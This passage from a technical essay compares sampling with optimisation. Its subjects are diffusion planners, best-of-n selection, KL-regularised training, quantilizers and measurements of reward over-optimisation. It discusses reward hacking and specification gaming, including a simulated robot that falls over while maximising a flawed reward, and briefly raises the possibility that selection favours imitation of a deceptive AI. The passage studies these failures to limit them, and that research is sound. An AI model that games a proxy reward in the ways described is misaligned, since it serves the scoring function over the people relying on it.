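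The training data showed a controller travelling between random locations in simulated mazes. A score of 100 matches the performance of a reference expert. IQL learns to act from the recorded data without planning, and MPPI is a standard trajectory optimiser.

| Maze | MPPI | IQL | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 33.2 | 47.4 | 113.9 |
| Medium, fixed goal | 10.2 | 34.9 | 121.5 |
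| Large, fixed goal | 5.1 | 58.6 | 123.0 |
| Average of all sizes, changing goal | 21.5 | 16.9 | 129.4 |

These results are impressive, but they are not evidence about exploiting errors, because MPPI used the true dynamics of the mazes and had no errors to exploit. It did badly because the only reward is at the goal, hundreds of steps away, and a search that never reaches the goal gets no indication of which plans are better.

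A more relevant experiment used Diffuser as the dynamics model for optimisers such as MPPI. These optimisers did no better than acting at random, although sampling plans from Diffuser worked well. Janner and colleagues conclude that Diffuser succeeds because it combines modelling with planning, not because its predictions are more accurate. This fits the idea that a model can be good to sample from but bad to optimise against. However, they do not report whether the optimisers exploited errors in the model. The optimisers may have failed for the same reason as in the mazes, or because Diffuser was not designed for step-by-step prediction.

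Diffuser with reward guidance had no clear advantage at making simulated robots run. It averaged 77.5, while CQL and IQL, which do not plan, averaged 77.6 and 77.0. Methods that use a learned model scored between 42.1 and 78.9. The highest score came from Trajectory Transformer, an autoregressive model of behaviour that plans with beam search. Evidently, a limited search can work too if it considers only behaviour that is fairly probable under the model.

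Diffuser can also go somewhat beyond its training data. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two straight paths where they crossed. In block-stacking tasks with new arrangements as goals, it averaged 52 on a scale where 100 is perfect, while the two other methods tested scored 0. The novelty is modest, since every part of the plan resembles something in the data. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) reports that diffusion planners tend to produce familiar routes and have trouble when a plan must also pass through an intermediate goal, a requirement absent from their training. Some of their routes were needlessly long and others were impossible.

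In all these tasks a simulator can determine whether a plan succeeded, so they don't address the worry that a search could find plans that only look good to the people judging them.

### Plans that pass through walls

Sampled plans can be impossible as well. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, gave Diffuser random starting points and goals in mazes and found that some of its routes went through walls, especially in the large maze. The more routes they sampled for each pair of points, the more often at least one went through a wall. The planner received only a start and a goal, so reward guidance can't have caused these errors, which look like the ordinary errors of a sampler.

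Guidance adds errors of its own. To sample from the intended distribution, the guide at each noise level should be

log (average of exp(reward) over the clean plans that could lie behind the noisy one)

The usual training method makes the second network estimate the average reward instead. Suppose a noisy plan could turn into either a good plan with a reward of 10 or a bad one with a reward of 0. If a small change raises the chance of the good plan from 50 to 60 per cent, the average reward rises by 1 but the correct quantity rises by only 0.18, so the guide pushes more than five times too hard. If the change raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the average rises by 0.01 but the correct quantity rises by 0.67, so the guide pushes far too weakly. Lee and Choi prove that for some noisy plans the error grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. This worst-case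 result does not show how large the error usually is.

To remedy this, they compare the plan with real behaviour after each step. The program finds the recorded trajectories most similar to the current plan, adds the same amount of noise to them, and works out the main directions in which they differ from one another. It then removes any part of the plan that does not lie along those directions. This requires no further training.

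| Task | Original planner | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, fixed goal | 119.5 | 136.3 |
| Mazes, changing goal | 129.4 | 138.9 |
| Running robots | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| The same, planning subgoals first | 55.3 | 86.7 |

The largest gains are for the four-legged robot, whose many joints give its plans far more dimensions. Without the correction, the planner often chose subgoals connected by a path through walls. When Lee and Choi steered plans towards unusual routes, they found some useful shortcuts but also impossible routes, most of which the correction seems to have repaired. This is encouraging for sampling novel plans, although the method can identify a route as possible only if the data contain similar ones.

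*Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) adds a second guide, a learned dynamics model that favours plans whose states follow from their actions. But both guides learn from the same recorded data as the planner, so all three may be unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations.

Guidance meant to keep a route safe can produce an unsafe one. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2026) studies planners that push a route away from a forbidden area while the diffusion model is still removing noise. The learned score pulls the route back towards realistic ones, but its strength is limited. The paper proves that if the safety push points away from the data and is strong enough, a small step will on average take the route further from realistic ones. In one example, an existing safety method meant to avoid both the maze walls and a forbidden circle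 produced a route that cut through the circle.

This makes it doubtful that unrealistic plans will simply fail without doing harm, since a robot that tries to follow such a route may hit something. Yang and colleagues' own planner avoids pushing on the route at all:

1. Group the states in the recorded data into a limited number of typical states.
2. Connect two typical states if the data contain a movement from one to the other.
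3. Delete the states that break a safety rule.
4. Find the best remaining path to the goal, taking into account both distance and how common each movement is in the data.
5. Use a diffusion model to fill in the short stretches between neighbouring states.

In 100 maze runs with random starts and goals, 98 per cent reached the goal without a collision, compared with 40 to 50 per cent for earlier methods. The fourth step is an exact search for the best path, but it did not produce the bizarre plans that trajectory optimisers find. The search can choose only among movements that have occurred, and the safety rule is an explicit check rather than a learned rating, so there are few errors to exploit.

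## Choosing the best of several samples

Developers of language models widely use methods between sampling and maximising, in which a model generates several responses and a scoring function selects one. The scoring function is usually a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which they would prefer. Minimum Bayes risk decoding also selects one of several samples, but it scores them by their agreement with one another. As the number of samples grows, selecting the best one becomes more like searching for the highest-scoring response possible, and researchers have measured the point at which this starts to make the responses worse.

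### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from a base model and returns the one with the highest rating. With n = 1, this is ordinary sampling. As n grows without limit, it becomes a search for the highest-rated response the base model can produce.

The KL divergence from the base model measures how far selection changes the distribution of responses. Suppose that no two responses have the same rating and that each has a negligible probability. Let u be the share of the base model's responses that rate lower than the selected one. The highest of n random values of u has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so

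KL(selected, base) = average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) = log n − (n − 1)/n

because log u averages −1/n. Many papers treated this formula as exact for every model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the selected response beats a fresh sample, as judged by the same ratings, at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

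| n | KL bound (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

Best-of-n also limits how often a rare response can be returned, and this limit matters more for safety. If a response has probability p under the base model, best-of-n returns it with probability at most n × p, because it must first appear among the n samples. If the base model writes a disastrous response once in a billion draws, the best of 64 is disastrous at most once in about 16 million, even if the reward model gives that response its highest rating.

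### KL-regularised training

Best-of-n needs n samples for every request. Developers can instead train the model itself to earn high ratings, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The training maximises

average reward − b × KL(trained, base)

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

p*(x) = base(x) × exp(reward(x)/b) / Z

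where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute p* into the objective, which becomes b log Z − b × KL(trained, p*). The first term is fixed, and the second is highest when the trained model equals p*.

A large b leaves the base model almost unchanged, and a small b turns training into a search for the response with the highest reward. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by 2.7 with b = 1, by about 22,000 with b = 0.1, and by about 10⁴³ with b = 0.01. Sharpening a language model to p⁴, as in the reasoning experiments described earlier, is the special case where the reward is log p and b is one third.

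### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a method with an explicit safety guarantee. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might contain the actions a person would take, weighted by their likelihood. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

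The proof takes two lines. Let D(a) be the probability of an action under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it can multiply no action's probability by more than 1/q. If costs are never negative, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a

expected cost under Q = sum of Q(a) × cost(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × cost(a)

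The proof does not use the ranking at all, so the bound holds however badly the scoring function rates the actions.

Suppose a program chooses trading plans by expected profit. Its base distribution consists of plans that professional traders might write, and one in 100,000 would cause a market crash that costs other people $100 million, so the expected cost of a random plan is $1,000. If the plans that cause a crash are also the most profitable, a maximiser chooses one every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the most profitable 1 per cent of plans, so it chooses one that causes a crash at most once in 1,000 times, for an expected cost of at most $100,000.

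Best-of-n has the same bound with n in place of 1/q, but its outputs rank slightly lower on average for the same bound. A random choice from the top tenth is better than 95 per cent of the base distribution on average, while the best of ten samples is better than 91 per cent. Taylor proved that if one knows only that the base distribution has a low expected harm, no method with the same guarantee achieves a higher rating than a quantilizer.

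### Where the guarantee fails

A very small q makes the bound useless. In the trading example, with q = 0.00001 the quantilizer may cause the crash every time, just as a maximiser would. The same happens at a moderate q if the base distribution is already unsafe. If 1 per cent of the traders' plans would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose only those plans.

The base distribution may be unsafe in practice, because nobody can write down a distribution of safe actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a language model trained on human writing to describe what a good and capable person would do. But the model might portray someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Drawing many samples and keeping the best also makes the selected text more likely to imitate something other than a person, such as a deceptive AI. The essay adds that the method needs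 many samples for little selection, since choosing the best of 1,024 provides only 10 bits. One reader replied that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer, only to be safer than systems that don't use a generative model.

Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If a program quantilizes ten daily decisions separately with q = 0.1, it can make a particular ten-day sequence up to 10¹⁰ times more likely, compared with at most ten times if it quantilizes the whole sequence at once. This matters when each step is harmless and only the combination does damage.

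The proof also assumes that costs are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers the case where actions can also have large benefits that the scoring function misses. People's actions may look acceptable on average because hidden benefits offset hidden harms, and a quantilizer might keep only the harmful actions. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, only plain imitation of people still has a guarantee.

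Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel but earned reward for leaning forward. When a program maximised this reward, the robot leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward, and they outperformed the maximiser on all three tasks. They did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, when using the top 1 per cent. They did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied. The networks learned from limited numbers of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly, so the experiments test the practical method more than the theorem.

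### Reward over-optimisation

Selecting responses for a higher rating can make them worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

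The proxy's ratings kept rising, while the gold ratings rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold ratings well:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. It implies that the gain disappears entirely at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If the best n were 64, the gain would disappear at about n = 900,000, so the decline under best-of-n is slow. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach its peak and to decline from it. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold rating at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that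 this may depend on their training settings.

The decline needs an explanation, because ordinary noise would not produce one. If the proxy rating equals the gold rating plus independent Gaussian noise, part of every apparent gain is real:

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of the gain in the proxy rating is real. The optimizer's curse, described in the section on known distributions, then leaves the chosen response worse than its proxy rating suggests, but it doesn't make quality fall. The gold ratings did fall, so the proxies' errors must have been different, such as larger errors among the highest-rated responses.

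### Why more samples can reduce accuracy

On questions with right and wrong answers, best-of-n gives a correct answer when the highest-rated correct sample rates above the highest-rated wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this to explain how accuracy changes with the number of samples. A second sample improves accuracy if a random correct answer usually rates above a random wrong one. With many samples, only the upper tails of the two groups' ratings matter. As n grows, accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

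Suppose the ratings of both groups follow bell curves. Correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w), but wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c). The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, then n* is about 7 for σ_w = 1.5, about 260 for σ_w = 1.3 and about 270,000 for σ_w = 1.2. Small differences in spread thus determine whether the problem appears after a few samples or never in practice. Beyond n*, wrong answers are selected increasingly often, and accuracy eventually approaches zero. Accuracy at small n is a poor predictor of this decline because it depends mostly on the means.

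Yano and colleagues estimate n* without knowing which answers are correct, by fitting two bell curves to the ratings and treating the higher-rated group as correct. This would fail if the reward model preferred wrong answers on average. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that under certain conditions, once an extra sample stops helping, no further samples will help, so it is safe to stop there. But performance averaged over easy and hard prompts can peak at several sample counts, so the best place to stop may differ between prompts.

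### Alternatives to best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed the decline for any task in which the reward model is fairly accurate on ordinary samples. Let ε² be its average squared error on the base model's responses. Since best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, the average squared error on selected responses is at most n × ε². This is the quantilizer argument with squared error in place of cost. The shortfall from a good comparison model is then at most about

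C/n + √n × ε

ignoring constants and logarithms. C is small if the base model often produces the kinds of response that the comparison model does. More samples reduce the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them, but increase the second. With ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the second term is 0.1 for n = 100 and reaches 1 for n = 10,000, where the guarantee is worthless. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow in this way. Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves ε.

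Their replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, draws many samples but selects less greedily:

1. Draw N responses and rate them.
2. Give each response the weight max(0, (rating − λ)/β), with λ set so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the responses in random order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The parameter β limits how much more likely any response can become, so N can grow without making the selection stricter. A response's weight rises linearly with its rating, whereas in KL-regularised training it rises exponentially. Huang and colleagues point out that exponential weights can fail to achieve the best guarantee whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

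The table compares the two methods on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH), using samples from the language model Phi-3-Mini. It gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sample. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
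| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made GSM8K answers worse than a single sample. With the two largest models, it gained 12 to 13 per cent, even with a huge number of samples. Many of the differences between best-of-n and the new method are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers tuned β but not n.

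In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend the simpler method, best-of-n. Block also co-wrote the 2025 paper. They judge a response by how often it beats another, and a reward model by how often it picks the wrong response from a pair, which is closer to how developers train and test these models. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen. It still over-optimises when n is too large, and they propose a variant that provably does not. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalises unfamiliar responses, whose ratings are less certain. On GSM8K, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy with the penalty kept improving.

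How hard one can safely select also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. In a simplified model where true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most

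σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K much above the logarithm therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. In the experiments, the peak gold rating grew in line with √(log M), although for the smallest proxy log M fitted about equally well. Either way, progress is slow, since multiplying the comparisons by 500 only doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6.

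### Conditioning on a rare property

The case for sampling over searching has to face an objection. If one samples only among outputs that meet a strict enough condition, sampling becomes a form of optimisation. Suppose a share q of a model's outputs have a rating above some threshold. Sampling under the condition that the rating exceeds it gives

p(x | rating above threshold) = p(x)/q

for outputs above the threshold and zero for the rest. This is exactly a quantilizer. As the threshold approaches the highest possible rating, only the highest-rated output remains. The protection does not vanish at any particular point but weakens in proportion to 1/q, like the limit on bad plans in the previous section.

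A strict condition also amplifies the generative model's errors. If the total variation distance between the learned and true distributions is δ, the distance after conditioning on a property with true probability q can be as large as δ/q. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.001 nats limits δ to at most about 2.2 per cent, but this bound guarantees nothing about the conditioned distribution if fewer than 2.2 per cent of outputs have the property.

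In the extreme case, the model has no relevant training data. Suppose random button presses in a video game beat the first opponent once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A training set of a million random games will almost certainly contain no wins. Conditioning the true distribution of games on a win would produce a winning game, but the result of conditioning the learned distribution depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Good average performance in training is almost no evidence of how well it will do so.

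Defenders of sampling reply that conditioning has worked very well in practice. Image generators routinely fulfil requests that nobody has made before, and the results are usually realistic, even though a random image would almost never match such a request. Rarity alone therefore does not make conditioning fail. Success seems to depend on whether the training data contain the parts of the request. A model can combine a familiar animal with a familiar setting, much as the planner Diffuser joined straight paths into V-shaped ones.

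These successes are weaker evidence about conditioning on an extreme rating. A request for an unusual picture specifies the picture's content but doesn't require it to score higher than nearly every other picture. The problems returned when researchers pushed towards extremes. Very strong guidance produced oversaturated 3D objects, training directly towards p⁴ made one language model collapse into very short answers, and using a weak reward model to select answers lowered accuracy on school mathematics.

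The strength of the objection also depends on how accurately the condition is checked. If a program can verify answers exactly, it will never select a wrong one, however many samples are drawn. A model that is right 1 per cent of the time then has a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 460 samples. Over-optimisation in the best-of-n experiments came from errors in the reward models, so these experiments support the objection only where a fallible scoring function checks the condition. Even an exact check covers only what it tests, so a plan can pass by reaching its goal and still have harmful side effects.

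The existing measurements cover a small part of the range in dispute. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples, the most in the 2022 study, amounts to about 16 bits of selection, while winning the imaginary video game would take 332 bits. Nobody could get a win by drawing samples and discarding the failures. A developer would have to train or guide the model towards one, and the n-fold limit on harmful outputs would then no longer apply.
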